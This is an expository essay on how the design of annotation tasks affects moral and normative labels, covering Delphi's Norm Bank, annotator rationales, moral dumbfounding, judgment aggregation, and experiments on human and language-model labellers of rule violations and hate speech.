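Talat and colleagues also argue that moral judgments shouldn't be averaged. They recall Francis Galton's 1907 report of a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the mean guess came very close to the truth. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight that could be checked. An average of moral judgments will usually reflect the majority's views, and the majority may be prejudiced. Their example is hostility towards Roma people, which is the majority view in some parts of Europe.

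This objection applies more to the model than to the labels. Talat and colleagues describe the labels as majority votes among three workers, but in the 2022 version of the Delphi paper, the labels come unchanged from the source datasets. For Social Chemistry, this usually means that one worker's rule determined the label. The averaging happens during training. If 60% of the workers who wrote about a kind of conduct condemned it, a model that gives the most likely verdict will condemn it every time, and the other 40% will not affect its answers.

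Jiang and colleagues checked Delphi's written verdicts on a sample of 1,000 examples by majority vote among three workers, which rated 91.2% of the verdicts plausible. However, plausibility is a low standard for a contested item. Someone who thinks reasonable people could call the white lie either rude or okay may find both verdicts plausible, just as she would tick both in a response set.

Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi as a description of people's judgments. Talat and colleagues also object that a model that gives moral verdicts can't be merely descriptive, because telling someone an act is wrong is telling them not to do it. A collection of conflicting judgments is useful to a researcher who wants to describe a society, but a system that gives advice has to choose between them.

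The 2022 version of the paper restates the descriptive aim at greater length. Jiang and colleagues write that they are not trying to say how people or machines ought to act, and that they don't endorse particular judgments in the Norm Bank. They compare their method to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for common patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. They also accept that a crowd can share a prejudice. Following Rawls's later work, they think general principles of justice should correct what a model learns from examples, and they say this is partly why they included the data on offensive posts.

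This answers part of the criticism. Describing what people think is a legitimate aim, and a description of a prejudiced majority can be accurate. But Delphi's output is "You shouldn't", not "Most of the people who wrote about this thought you shouldn't", so a user is likely to take it as advice. The descriptive aim also sets a higher standard for the labels, because they have to match what some group of people actually thinks. Jiang and colleagues describe the Norm Bank as "representative of people's morality and ethics". About 87% of its examples come from Social Chemistry, the work of 137 people, of whom 89% were white and nearly all were long-term residents of the United States.

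## Asking annotators for their reasons

A grade of "bad" shows that someone condemned an action but not why, so some researchers require a rationale with each verdict. When crowdworkers label web pages, this requirement makes them more accurate and more likely to agree. In moral judgment, reasons seldom reverse a verdict already given, though thinking about reasons before answering can shift the verdict. Rationales also show that people who give the same verdict may agree about little else.

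### A baseline from web search

In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers how relevant web pages were to search queries. In the standard task, workers only rated each page on a four-point scale. In the rationale task, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support their rating. Five workers judged each of the 700 pages in both tasks, and the researchers compared their ratings with reference judgments from TREC, a long-running evaluation of search engines.

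The table shows the results when the scale is reduced to "relevant" and "not relevant". The last row comes from *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, in which Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the same judgments, so it is not a replication.

| | Standard task | Rationale task |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| One worker matches the reference | 65% | 80% |
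| Majority of five workers matches the reference | 84% | 92% |

The researchers ignored the copied sentences when they calculated these figures, so the gain didn't come from using the rationales. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that workers who have to find evidence think harder and are less tempted to click at random. Giving a rationale added little time for experienced workers, who averaged 29 seconds per page with one and 27 seconds without.

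The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, because the figures for the standard task are hard to reconcile. A kappa of 0.61 means that two workers agreed on at least 80% of the pages. If each was right 65% of the time and their mistakes were independent, they would have agreed on only 55% ($0.65^2 + 0.35^2$), so they must have made many of the same mistakes. But even with independent mistakes, a majority of five such workers would be right only 76% of the time, and shared mistakes would normally lower that figure instead of raising it to 84%.

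Workers on Mechanical Turk also choose which tasks to accept. Both tasks paid five cents, so the rationale task may have kept more of the people willing to work carefully for that amount. Kutlu and colleagues checked the 43% of the data they still had and found that experienced and inexperienced workers both did better with rationales. So experience doesn't explain the gain, but differences in workers' diligence still might.

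The reference judgments show that agreement rose because workers got more answers right. Moral datasets have no reference judgments. If asking for rationales raised kappa by as much for moral verdicts, it might be because annotators read more carefully or because they moved towards whichever verdict was easier to defend.

Some verdicts are easier to justify than others. Kutlu and colleagues point out that one sentence is enough to show that a page is relevant but can't rule out relevance in the rest of the page. Some workers who answered "not relevant" just wrote "N/A" as their rationale. Similarly, an annotator who calls the white lie wrong can write "he lied to his host", but one who sees nothing wrong has to explain why there is nothing to object to. If annotators avoid answers that are awkward to justify, requiring a rationale could increase the share of "wrong" verdicts, even if every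 answer requires one.

McDonnell and colleagues also showed one worker's answer, and the sentences that worker had copied, to four others, who confirmed or changed the answer. These reviewers corrected 82% of the first worker's mistakes and introduced none. Their kappa was 0.85, but all four had seen the same answer before giving their own, so some of their agreement may have been deference. The reference judgments show that the reviewers improved the labels. Moral verdicts have no such reference, so a researcher could see that people agreed more after reading someone else's opinion but not whether the labels had improved.

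The copied sentences can also be used to filter judgments. When the researchers discarded judgments whose sentences overlapped little with those of other workers, the accuracy of the majority rose from 92% to 96%. But Kutlu and colleagues report that the same kind of filter lowered accuracy in *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with about 25,000 judgments. In moral annotation, this filter would discard judgments from people with unusual reasons for their verdicts, and the remaining rationales would show a consensus created by the filter.

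### Reasons that come after the verdict

Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, had people choose between two options in a moral dilemma, then read reasons and choose again. Some read only reasons for their choice, some only reasons for the other option, and some both. People were more likely to switch after reading only opposing reasons, but the effect was small, and most in every group kept their original choice. People also rated the reasons that supported their original choice more favourably. In a study of political issues, Stanley and other colleagues found that people who kept their positions often became more confident after reading reasons on both sides.

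These results suggest that adding a box for reasons after the verdict will leave most verdicts unchanged. However, the participants evaluated reasons that researchers had supplied. Annotators who write their own reasons may notice that they can't think of a good one, but they can also choose only reasons that support their verdict, which makes them even less likely to change it.

Some people also change their answers without being given any reasons. In the control group of *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, people judged a dispute from Reddit, picked the topic it was about, and judged it again. In 5.3% of cases, they switched verdicts or kept the same verdict with less confidence. The figure was 15.9% for people who saw what share of Reddit users disagreed with them but none of those users' arguments. Rehren (2020) compared people's moral judgments at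 different times and likewise found that reasons did not easily explain the changes.

An annotator who changes her verdict after writing a rationale may have changed it for some other reason. To isolate the effect of the rationale, researchers need a comparison group that answers twice without writing anything.

### Reasons considered before the verdict

Thinking about reasons may have more influence on people who haven't yet committed themselves. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, had people read about consensual sex between a brother and sister, followed by a strong or a weak argument that it was acceptable. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved because incest produces unhealthy children, a reason that doesn't apply if the couple use contraception. The strong argument produced more accepting judgments than the weak one among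 people who had to wait two minutes before answering, but the strength of the argument made no clear difference among those who answered at once.

This suggests that people weighed the argument when they had time to think. But it is one experiment with one unusual story, and the researchers supplied the argument. An annotator who has two minutes to write her own rationale may spend them looking for reasons to support her first reaction.

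Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, provide evidence closer to what annotators do. In three experiments, two of them preregistered, they compared people who thought about reasons for their choices with people who answered intuitively or thought about their intuitions. They analysed the choices with a model that has three parameters. A person follows the consequences with probability $C$. If she doesn't, she follows the relevant moral norm with probability $N$. If she follows neither, she does nothing with probability $I$. When an action breaks a norm but does more good than harm, the probability that she chooses it is

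$$C + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I).$$

Thinking about reasons reliably raised $N$ but had no reproducible effect on $C$ or $I$. In a hypothetical case where $C$ is 0.25, $I$ is 0.5, and thinking about reasons raises $N$ from 0.2 to 0.4, the share of people who choose the action falls from 55% to 47.5%. Asking for a rationale could therefore reverse the majority label on a contested item while leaving people about as divided as before.

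According to PsyPost, the researchers said they did not control which reasons people thought about. The effect might therefore depend on the kind of reason a form asks for. *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2008) found that people judged dilemmas differently depending on whether the dilemma drew attention to moral rules or to consequences. A form that asks "Which rule did he break?" might produce different verdicts from one that asks "Who was hurt?"

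### Verdicts that people can't justify

*Moral dumbfounding* occurs when someone maintains a moral verdict but can't give a reason for it. In the standard example, a brother and sister have sex once, use contraception, tell nobody, and come to no harm. Many people call this wrong and give reasons that the story has already ruled out. When an interviewer points that out, they still call it wrong. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who made the phenomenon well known, took it as evidence that intuition produces most moral judgments and that the reasons come afterwards.

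How often moral dumbfounding occurs depends heavily on the response format. In *Searching for Moral Dumbfounding*, McHugh and colleagues (2017) first challenged people's reasons in interviews, then moved the task to a computer. In one version, people could tick a prepared answer stating only that the conduct was wrong, and rates of dumbfounding were high for every story. The researchers then replaced that answer with one admitting that the conduct was wrong but the participant couldn't think of a reason. They also let people write their own reasons and looked for answers that only repeated the verdict.

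| Sample | Ticked the admission of having no reason | Ticked it or wrote an answer without a reason |
|---|---|---|
| College students | 20% | 32% |
| Mechanical Turk workers | 16% | 24% |

The first version may have overstated dumbfounding, because people could easily tick "it's just wrong" without admitting that they lacked a reason. Admitting this is more embarrassing, and some students avoided doing so but then wrote an answer that contained no reason. Counting only the students who ticked the admission would have missed more than a third of those who were dumbfounded. A researcher who counts only the annotators who admit to having no reason will therefore find less dumbfounding than one who also checks what the others write.

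Critics have questioned whether dumbfounding happens at all. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) asked people whether they thought the conduct might cause harm, and whether they thought breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself. When they excluded everyone who endorsed either reason, too little dumbfounding remained to be statistically significant. McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, reply that endorsing a reason doesn't prove that it produced the verdict. They argue that a person should also be able to state the reason unprompted and apply it consistently to other cases. They still found dumbfounding by that stricter standard.

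A list of reasons will tend to undercount dumbfounding, because people can tick a reason that had never occurred to them. A blank box will tend to overcount it, because people may have a reason that they can't put into words. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) suggests that people condemn the siblings because what the siblings did could easily have caused harm, even though it didn't. People might find this reason hard to express. When the researchers drew attention to the harm that might have occurred, people judged such conduct more severely. This supports the explanation, but it also shows that listing possible reasons can change people's verdicts as well as record the reasons for them.

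Dataset builders have to decide what to do with annotators who give no reason. Suppose six of ten annotators say an act is wrong, but three of the six can't say why, while the other four say it is acceptable and all give reasons. If the researchers reject verdicts without reasons, the count changes from 6–4 for "wrong" to 4–3 for "acceptable". That might be right for a dataset of arguments, but it would be a mistake in one meant to record what people think, because the three excluded annotators do think the act is wrong.

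### Majorities on reasons and majorities on verdicts

Even when every annotator gives a clear reason, a label based on their reasons can differ from one based on their verdicts. Suppose a man posts an embarrassing photo of a friend. Three annotators agree that this is wrong if and only if it harms her and she did not consent, but they disagree about what happened.

| | Did it harm her? | Did it lack her consent? | Was it wrong? |
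|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | yes | yes | yes |
| Annotator B | yes | no | no |
| Annotator C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each annotator's answers are consistent, and everyone accepts the rule that an act is wrong when it causes harm without consent. One majority says the act caused harm and a different majority says there was no consent, yet most annotators say the act was not wrong. A researcher who asks for verdicts therefore records "not wrong", while one who asks about harm and consent and then applies the rule records "wrong".

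List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can accept every consistent set of individual answers, treat all the annotators alike, combine the answers to every question in the same way, and always give a complete and consistent set of collective answers. A researcher can avoid the contradiction by treating the questions differently, for example by voting on the conditions and deriving the verdict from the results. But here that produces a label that two of the three annotators reject, so it is a poor choice for a dataset meant to predict people's verdicts.

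Adding more annotators doesn't remove the problem. If 60% of people say that the photo caused harm and 60% say that it lacked consent, the share who say both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. If the two answers are unrelated, that share is 36%, so almost two-thirds of the crowd would deny that posting the photo was wrong.

Strong agreement on each condition helps. If 80% of people affirm each of two necessary conditions, at least 60% must affirm both, so the majority verdict has to match the majority's answers on the conditions. With three conditions, as few as 40% might affirm all of them, and the contradiction can return. Filtering each reason separately for agreement therefore becomes less reliable as researchers ask about more reasons.

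Annotators can also agree on a verdict without sharing any reason for it. One might call the white lie wrong because all lying is wrong, another because the host had already bought the food, and a third because the other guests would find out and be hurt. None of these reasons would win a majority vote, although the verdict is unanimous. A small change to the story may also end the agreement. If the host had not yet bought any food, the second annotator might change her mind.

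### What lay behind twenty people's kidney decisions

The coin-flip experiment with kidney patients showed that a forced choice can hide indecision, but not why people chose as they did. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed twenty members of the American public for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Each participant chose between patients in three pairs and explained the choices. The last two pairs were the same for everyone and came from earlier research in which many people had answered them differently on different occasions. In these two pairs, participants chose Patient A by 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

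In the last pair, patient A had a dependent and could expect to gain ten years of life from the kidney, while patient B had no dependents and could expect twenty. One participant chose A because A had waited longer and the other differences seemed to cancel out. Another chose A because ten more years could give A's child time to grow up, but said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A forced choice would record these as identical votes. If A had waited less time, the first participant might well have voted differently, while the second probably would not have.

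People also valued the same fact for different reasons. Some valued time on the waiting list because they thought it showed how urgently a patient needed a kidney, some because of the suffering on dialysis, and others because they thought it fair to serve people in order. Half of the participants did not count each extra year or dependent equally. For example, some cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not whether the patient had one or two. A model that gives every dependent the same weight would misrepresent these participants even if it predicted their choices in these pairs.

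Six of the twenty interviewees expressed uncertainty or low confidence, and some said that more information about the patients could change their decision, as answers to clarifying questions can. Four changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature should count, which is different from reversing a choice between patients. Two of them changed their minds about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another first said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, then began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant.

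The interviews show that asking for reasons can change the reasons people give. They can't show how often asking changes the verdict, because the study had no comparison group that chose without explaining. Twenty people are also too few to estimate how common each way of deciding is among the public.

The most useful explanations concerned particular pairs of patients. When the researchers later asked participants to describe their general strategy, many said they gave each feature a weight, but they could only roughly rank the features. They also often confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as a policy. Asking annotators to explain each verdict as they give it will probably be more informative than asking them to describe their principles at the end.

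### Recording reasons as ratings

Interviews are too slow for a large dataset, so Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, collected reasons mainly as ratings. Their dataset, UniMoral, has moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Some are based on stories from psychological tests and others on Reddit posts. A language model wrote two possible actions for each dilemma. Annotators chose one and explained why in their own words, then rated from 1 to 5 how much each of eight factors, including emotions, relationships, laws and politeness, had contributed to their choice. They also rated how well the choice fitted four ethical principles, such as following rules or doing good for the majority.

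Ratings let annotators report that several things mattered, and they let researchers compare answers across languages. For example, Hindi and Arabic speakers gave more weight to sacred values, and Chinese speakers gave more weight to politeness. Speakers of every language gave the most weight to "moral". Researchers learn little from that rating about why people chose as they did, because the question was already about a moral choice.

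The ratings also don't show which way a factor pushed an annotator. In the case of the student who might report her best friend for cheating, one annotator may say she should stay silent to protect the friendship, while another says she should report it because she cares what happens to her friend. Both could rate "relationships" as 5. Their written explanations would show the difference, which is a good reason to collect explanations as well as ratings.

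Only three people judged each dilemma, so a majority on a reason may be only two ratings. Kumar and Jurgens report that choices across the dataset split almost equally between the two actions, and take this as a sign that preferences vary. But the order of the actions has no fixed moral meaning, so the overall split would be equal even if everyone agreed on every dilemma, provided the preferred action came first half the time. To measure disagreement, they would have to compare the three choices for each dilemma.

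UniMoral cannot show whether asking for reasons changes verdicts, because the annotators who answered all the questions and those who only chose an action judged different dilemmas. In each language, the long version covered 194 dilemmas (582 individual responses) and the short version covered 294 others (882 responses). (These figures add up to 8,784 responses for all six languages, but the paper states a total of 5,256.) If choices were more divided in one version, the cause could be either the questions or the dilemmas.

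Even with the same dilemmas, the order of the questions would complicate the comparison. Each person who completed the long version judged seven dilemmas, choosing an action in each before explaining it. They made their first choice before the request for reasons, but from the second dilemma onwards they knew they would have to justify themselves. If that knowledge affects verdicts, the effect should appear only after the first dilemma. Researchers could check this by using the same dilemmas in both versions, randomly assigning annotators to a version, and shuffling the order of the dilemmas for each person.

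## From question to trained model: rule violations and hate speech

Dataset builders usually collect labels to train a model, so they need to know whether the way they ask a question also affects the trained model. Two research teams tested this by questioning separate groups of annotators in different ways and training a model on each group's answers. When one group described objects and another judged them, both the labels and the models differed. When only the screen layout changed, the models' predictions were more alike than the annotators' labels were.

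### Describing a dog and judging it

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented rules for photographs of clothes, meals and dogs, and for comments from online discussions. Each rule lists three features, and a photograph or comment breaks the rule if it has any of them.

| Material | Features that break the rule | Extra violations from factual answers |
|---|---|---|
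| Clothes, for an office or school | a lot of bare skin; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | under 8 points |
| School meals | a lot of sugar; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs, for an apartment building | large; not well groomed; aggressive appearance | 15 to 20 points |
| Comments, for a discussion forum | negative remarks about race, religion or another sensitive characteristic; threats; obscene language | under 8 points |

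One group of Mechanical Turk workers answered factual questions, such as whether a dog was large, without hearing about any rule. If a worker ticked at least one of the three features, the researchers counted that as a violation. The other group read the rule, said whether the dog broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Each material had 2,000 objects, and twenty people from each group judged each object. The factual answers produced more violations for all four materials, even though the two methods should give the same result because the rule depends only on the three features.

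Balagopalan and colleagues also compared the two groups' answers for each object separately. The answers differed significantly for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, so chance alone could produce the figure for comments. The question clearly affected the labels for individual meals, especially where the facts were in dispute. The two groups' answers differed significantly for 63% of the meals on which at least 20% of the factual answers disagreed with the rest.

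Workers were not assigned to groups strictly at random. The researchers released the versions of the task in batches, one after another, and barred anyone who had done one version from doing another with the same material. Judging also took longer and paid slightly more, so it may have attracted somewhat different workers. Such differences are unlikely to explain the gap, because it ran in the same direction for all four materials and remained when the researchers adjusted for the workers' age and gender.

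Two other explanations also found little support. On a sample of the objects, it made no significant difference whether people were asked if the object violated the rule or if it complied, so this was not another case of the difference between "forbid" and "allow". It also didn't matter whether people marked the features before or after giving their verdict.

### Why a feature may not make a violation

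Part of the gap may come from how the researchers combined the factual answers. Suppose a small, tidy, placid dog has none of the three features, but people wrongly tick each feature 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, 14% of them ($1-0.95^3$) will tick at least one feature and so count as finding a violation. If people who judge the rule directly also err 5% of the time, only 5% of them will find one.

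Combining the answers can also create agreement. If three of ten people tick only "large", three tick only "not well groomed" and three tick only "aggressive", nine of the ten count as finding a violation, although no feature has more than three votes. But this can't fully explain the gap, because the factual group also ticked 11 of the 12 features more often when the researchers compared the features one at a time.

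Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the object the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a mistake could then harm someone. Calling a medium-sized dog large is a harmless error, whereas wrongly finding that it breaks the building's rule could cost its owner a home. Suppose an annotator thinks there is a probability $q$ that the dog counts as large. If wrongly finding a violation costs $a$ and wrongly missing one costs $b$, she does better to find a violation only when $(1-q)a < qb$, which means

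$$q > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold is 0.75, and an annotator who puts the probability at 0.6 will call the dog large but won't find a violation. Suppose three of ten annotators put the probability above 0.75, four put it between 0.5 and 0.75, and three put it below 0.5. The factual question gives 7 to 3 for a violation and the direct question gives 7 to 3 against, so the label flips without any change in agreement. The same can happen when a question's polarity changes.

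This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it. In *Study*, an MIT News article about the research, Balagopalan likewise presents the greater leniency of direct judgments as a hypothesis.

People may also interpret a rule by its purpose. An ambulance is plainly a vehicle, but some people will deny that it breaks a rule against vehicles in the park when it enters to collect a patient. In *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida found that a rule's text and purpose both affect whether people think someone has broken it, but the text has more influence. Blame also affects these judgments. In *Rule is a dual character concept*, Almeida, Struchiner and Hannikainen (2023) found that only about half of participants say a person broke a rule when she went against its text through no fault of her own.

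To test whether the factual group simply lacked context, Balagopalan and colleagues gave a third group the factual questions with a hint about their purpose. For dogs, the stated purpose was to identify those that "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces". The average answers still differed from the direct judgments for all four materials, and the hint had no significant effect for meals and dogs. So a lack of context doesn't explain the gap. The hint is a weaker test of the other two explanations, because this group still didn't know that ticking a feature would count against anyone.

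A similar gap seems likely in moral annotation. All ten annotators of the white lie would agree that the guest said something untrue, but only seven called the lie wrong when they had to choose. A researcher who asked whether the guest lied, and stored each "yes" as "wrong", would record ten judgments of "wrong" instead of seven. Similarly, the Commonsense Norm Bank apparently converted "not offensive or lewd" into "good".

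The size of the gap may not carry over to judgments of everyday conduct. Balagopalan and colleagues gave people explicit rules with three listed features, whereas people judging everyday conduct have no such list and may disagree about which features count. The researchers also didn't ask whether the rules were fair or whether breaking them was wrong. Someone can judge that a skirt violates a dress code and still think the wearer did nothing wrong.

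### Training on descriptions, testing on judgments

Balagopalan and colleagues next trained models on each kind of label, using an image model for the photographs and a language model for the comments. They tested all models on new items that people had judged directly against the rules. The models trained on factual answers were less accurate and more often predicted violations where people had found none.

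To show how much accuracy was lost, the researchers deliberately damaged the training data in other ways. Using factual answers lowered accuracy as much as adding random errors to 20% to 40% of the labels, or removing 50% to 95% of the data. For the comments, a larger language model improved accuracy by 2.1% when both models learned from factual answers, while switching the smaller model to direct judgments improved it by 5.5%. This comparison is rough because results for the comments varied a good deal between training runs.

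The test was bound to favour the models trained on direct judgments, since its labels came from the same question. A test with factual labels would probably have favoured the others. The experiment therefore measures how much worse a model does when it is trained on one question and used to answer another. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that a system meant to reproduce human decisions should learn from human decisions, which seems right. They leave open whether people judge better if they settle the facts first.

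Collecting more answers to the factual question wouldn't solve the problem, because the model would only learn the same harshness more precisely. The cheapest precaution is to label a test set using the question the model will have to answer in use. For example, a moral model that correctly detects whether a story contains a lie may still misjudge whether the lie was wrong.

### The same tweets in five layouts

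In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) kept the definitions fixed and changed only how the screen presented the task. They recruited 917 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, to say whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. In each layout, three people judged each of the 3,000 tweets, and nobody judged more than fifty.

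| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both labels and "neither" on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| D: hate speech for all the tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
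| E: offensive language for all the tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

Layout A produced the fewest positive labels of both kinds. Some annotators may have selected one label and moved on when both applied. Seeing the two labels together may also have made people think more about the difference between them. Kern and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart. They regret not adding a version of layout A that listed offensive language first, since the hate speech button always came first.

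If annotators did stop after one tick, that would be another reason to ask about each verdict separately when collecting response sets. But the effect of using a single screen has varied between experiments. Kern and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which annotators labelled more tweets offensive on one screen (40.0%) than on two (35.4% or 33.8%, depending on the order), the reverse of the later result.

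In layouts D and E, annotators applied each label less often when it came in the second half of the task. For offensive language, the share fell from 59.0% to 54.4%. In an abstract for Destatis' *Conference on Foundations and Advances of Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024), the team also reported that tweets later in an annotator's batch were less likely to receive either label in all five layouts. Beck, Eckman and colleagues also found in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* that item order changed annotators' judgments.

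Fatigue is one possible cause. Another is that people become harder to shock after reading dozens of insults. Moral judgments could shift in a similar way, since a white lie may seem trivial after reading about several assaults. Shuffling the items for each annotator spreads these effects across the dataset instead of concentrating them on the last items, but it doesn't remove them.

The choice of tweets probably made the layouts look more important than they would in an ordinary sample. Kern and colleagues drew their tweets from an existing dataset and deliberately included many contested ones, so the three earlier annotators had disagreed on 64% of the tweets they used. A small influence is most likely to change a label when the item is contested, as the experiments with moral adjectives showed.

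### What the models learned from each layout

Kern and colleagues trained separate versions of BERT, a language model often used to classify text, on each layout's answers. They tested the models on 750 new tweets with labels from all five layouts. The accuracy figures in the table are averages over ten training runs. They show *balanced accuracy*, the mean of a model's accuracy on positive examples and its accuracy on negative examples, so random guessing would score 50%.

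The best and worst layouts were only 3.0 points apart for offensive language and 2.3 points apart for hate speech. Models tested on the layout they were trained on did no better than models tested on a different one, but for the dress codes and dogs, matching the training question to the test question clearly helped. The simplest explanation is that describing and judging are different tasks, whereas the Prolific annotators all applied the same definitions.

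The models also agreed with one another more than the annotators did. For hate speech, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 between the majority labels of any two layouts, and from 0.75 to 0.84 between the models' predictions. Training seems to have removed much of the variation between layouts.

Some of that variation was probably due to chance. Suppose 60% of people would call a tweet hate speech. The majority of three people drawn at random will call it hate speech 65% of the time, so two separate groups of three will reach the same majority only 54% of the time, even on identical screens. Kern and colleagues had no second group using the same layout, so they can't separate chance disagreement from the effect of the layout. The shares in the table are firmer evidence, since each comes from about 9,000 answers.

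The experiment is a good reason to publish a moral dataset's annotation screens along with its labels. It is weaker evidence about how much layout would change moral judgments, because the annotators had definitions and examples to apply. People who judge whether conduct is wrong usually get neither, so the layout might influence them more. Kern and colleagues recommend varying the layout within a project so that no single version determines every label.

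### A labeller that agrees with itself

Researchers increasingly give this work to language models, which don't get tired and can repeat a task as often as anyone likes. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, put the same 3,000 tweets to seven models, including GPT-5.4, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. They varied three features of the task:

- whether the model labelled hate speech and offensive language in separate requests, or together with one or the other first
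- whether it saw one tweet at a time or a batch of six
- whether it also had to state its confidence in each label.

These choices make twelve designs ($3\times2\times2$). Each model completed every design three times, which gave about 756,000 answers for each label. The models replied with short codes instead of "yes" and "no", so the results are hard to compare with the yes/no bias found in moral dilemmas.

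A model can answer consistently within each design and still change its answers between designs. For example, it might always call a certain tweet hate speech when it sees the tweet alone, and never when the tweet is in a batch. Repeating either design wouldn't reveal this difference, so Reiter and colleagues measured two kinds of agreement. *Reliability* is agreement between runs of the same design, and its median kappa was 0.91. To measure *sensitivity*, they took the most common of each model's three answers in each design and compared the designs in pairs. The median kappa fell to 0.76. Using the most common answer removes some random variation, so randomness between runs can't explain the drop.

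Agreement with the human majority was even lower, at 0.54. Getting nearly the same labels from repeated runs of one design is therefore weak evidence that another reasonable design, or people, would give those labels.

The design also changed how many tweets received each label. Showing six tweets at once, which cuts the cost by about three-quarters, lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 points on average. Much of that drop came from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose share fell by 20 points; the average fall across the other six was about 3.5. Batching raised the share labelled hate speech in three models and lowered it in four, so no single correction would suit them all. Across all combinations of model and design, that share ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

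Reiter and colleagues calculated a 95% margin of error for an estimate of how common hate speech is, adding one source of uncertainty at a time.

| Sources of uncertainty included | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tweets | ±1.5 points | ±1.7 points |
| and repeated runs | ±1.6 | ±1.8 |
| and task design | ±11.1 | ±11.4 |
| and choice of model | ±12.8 | ±17.7 |

They also report that the variance from all sources together is 76.7 times the variance from sampling alone for offensive language, and 110.6 times for hate speech. These multiples depend on the number of tweets. With 300 tweets instead of 3,000, the sampling variance would be ten times as large. If the variance from the other sources stayed the same, the first multiple would fall to $1 + 75.7/10$, or about 8.6. The margins in the table are easier to interpret, and they show that labelling more tweets with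 the same model and design would hardly help.

### People, models and stated confidence

Reiter and colleagues compared the models with the people who had used Kern's five layouts. None of those layouts included a question about confidence, so the fairest comparison leaves out the model designs that did. The standard deviation of the share labelled offensive was 4.6 points across the remaining model designs and 3.3 across the human layouts. For hate speech, it was 5.1 and 2.7. By this measure, the models were 1.4 times as sensitive to design as people were for offensive language and 1.9 times for hate speech, but the models' designs differed from the human layouts, and the models' figures include the erratic Llama 3.1 8B.

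Testing a design on people may not reveal how a model will respond to it. Asking for the hate speech and offensive language labels together lowered the share of items that people labeled offensive by 6.0 points but raised the share that models labeled offensive. The models' share rose by 1.1 points when hate speech came first, as it did on the screen people saw, and by 2.7 points when offensive language came first.

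Stated confidence was more useful than Reiter and colleagues suggest. Their appendix reports how well low average confidence identified the tweets whose labels changed between designs. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, GPT-5.4 scored 0.93 for both labels, and the other models scored between 0.68 and 0.93. A researcher with a small budget for human annotators could sensibly send them the tweets about which such a model was least confident. Reiter and colleagues are right that anyone estimating a total still needs to compare designs, partly because asking for confidence changed the labels. High confidence also doesn't mean that people would agree with the label, since the models' confidence matched their own consistency much better than it matched human answers.

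### From tweets to moral verdicts

Reiter and colleagues kept the wording of their definitions fixed and trained no models on the labels, so their results don't show how wording affects labels or how the labels affect a trained model. Wording can matter at least as much as design. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded a prompt about investors in ways meant to preserve its meaning. Rearranging the clauses moved the annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other versions, while replacing words with synonyms moved them by only 3 points, which could be due to chance.

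An experiment on rules comes closer to moral dilemmas than the examples of investors and tweets do. In *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), language models read short stories and judged whether someone had broken a rule. Changing the general instructions, or the descriptions of the points on the rating scale, significantly changed their answers. But under every version, the rule's text and purpose still influenced the verdicts, as they do with people.

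A model may therefore be more reliable for judging which of two acts is the clearer violation than for judging how many acts are violations. The count matters more for a moral dataset with two-way labels, because a shift of the whole scale changes the label of every item near the boundary. A researcher can check for this shift by giving a model the same items in several reasonable designs and counting how many labels change.
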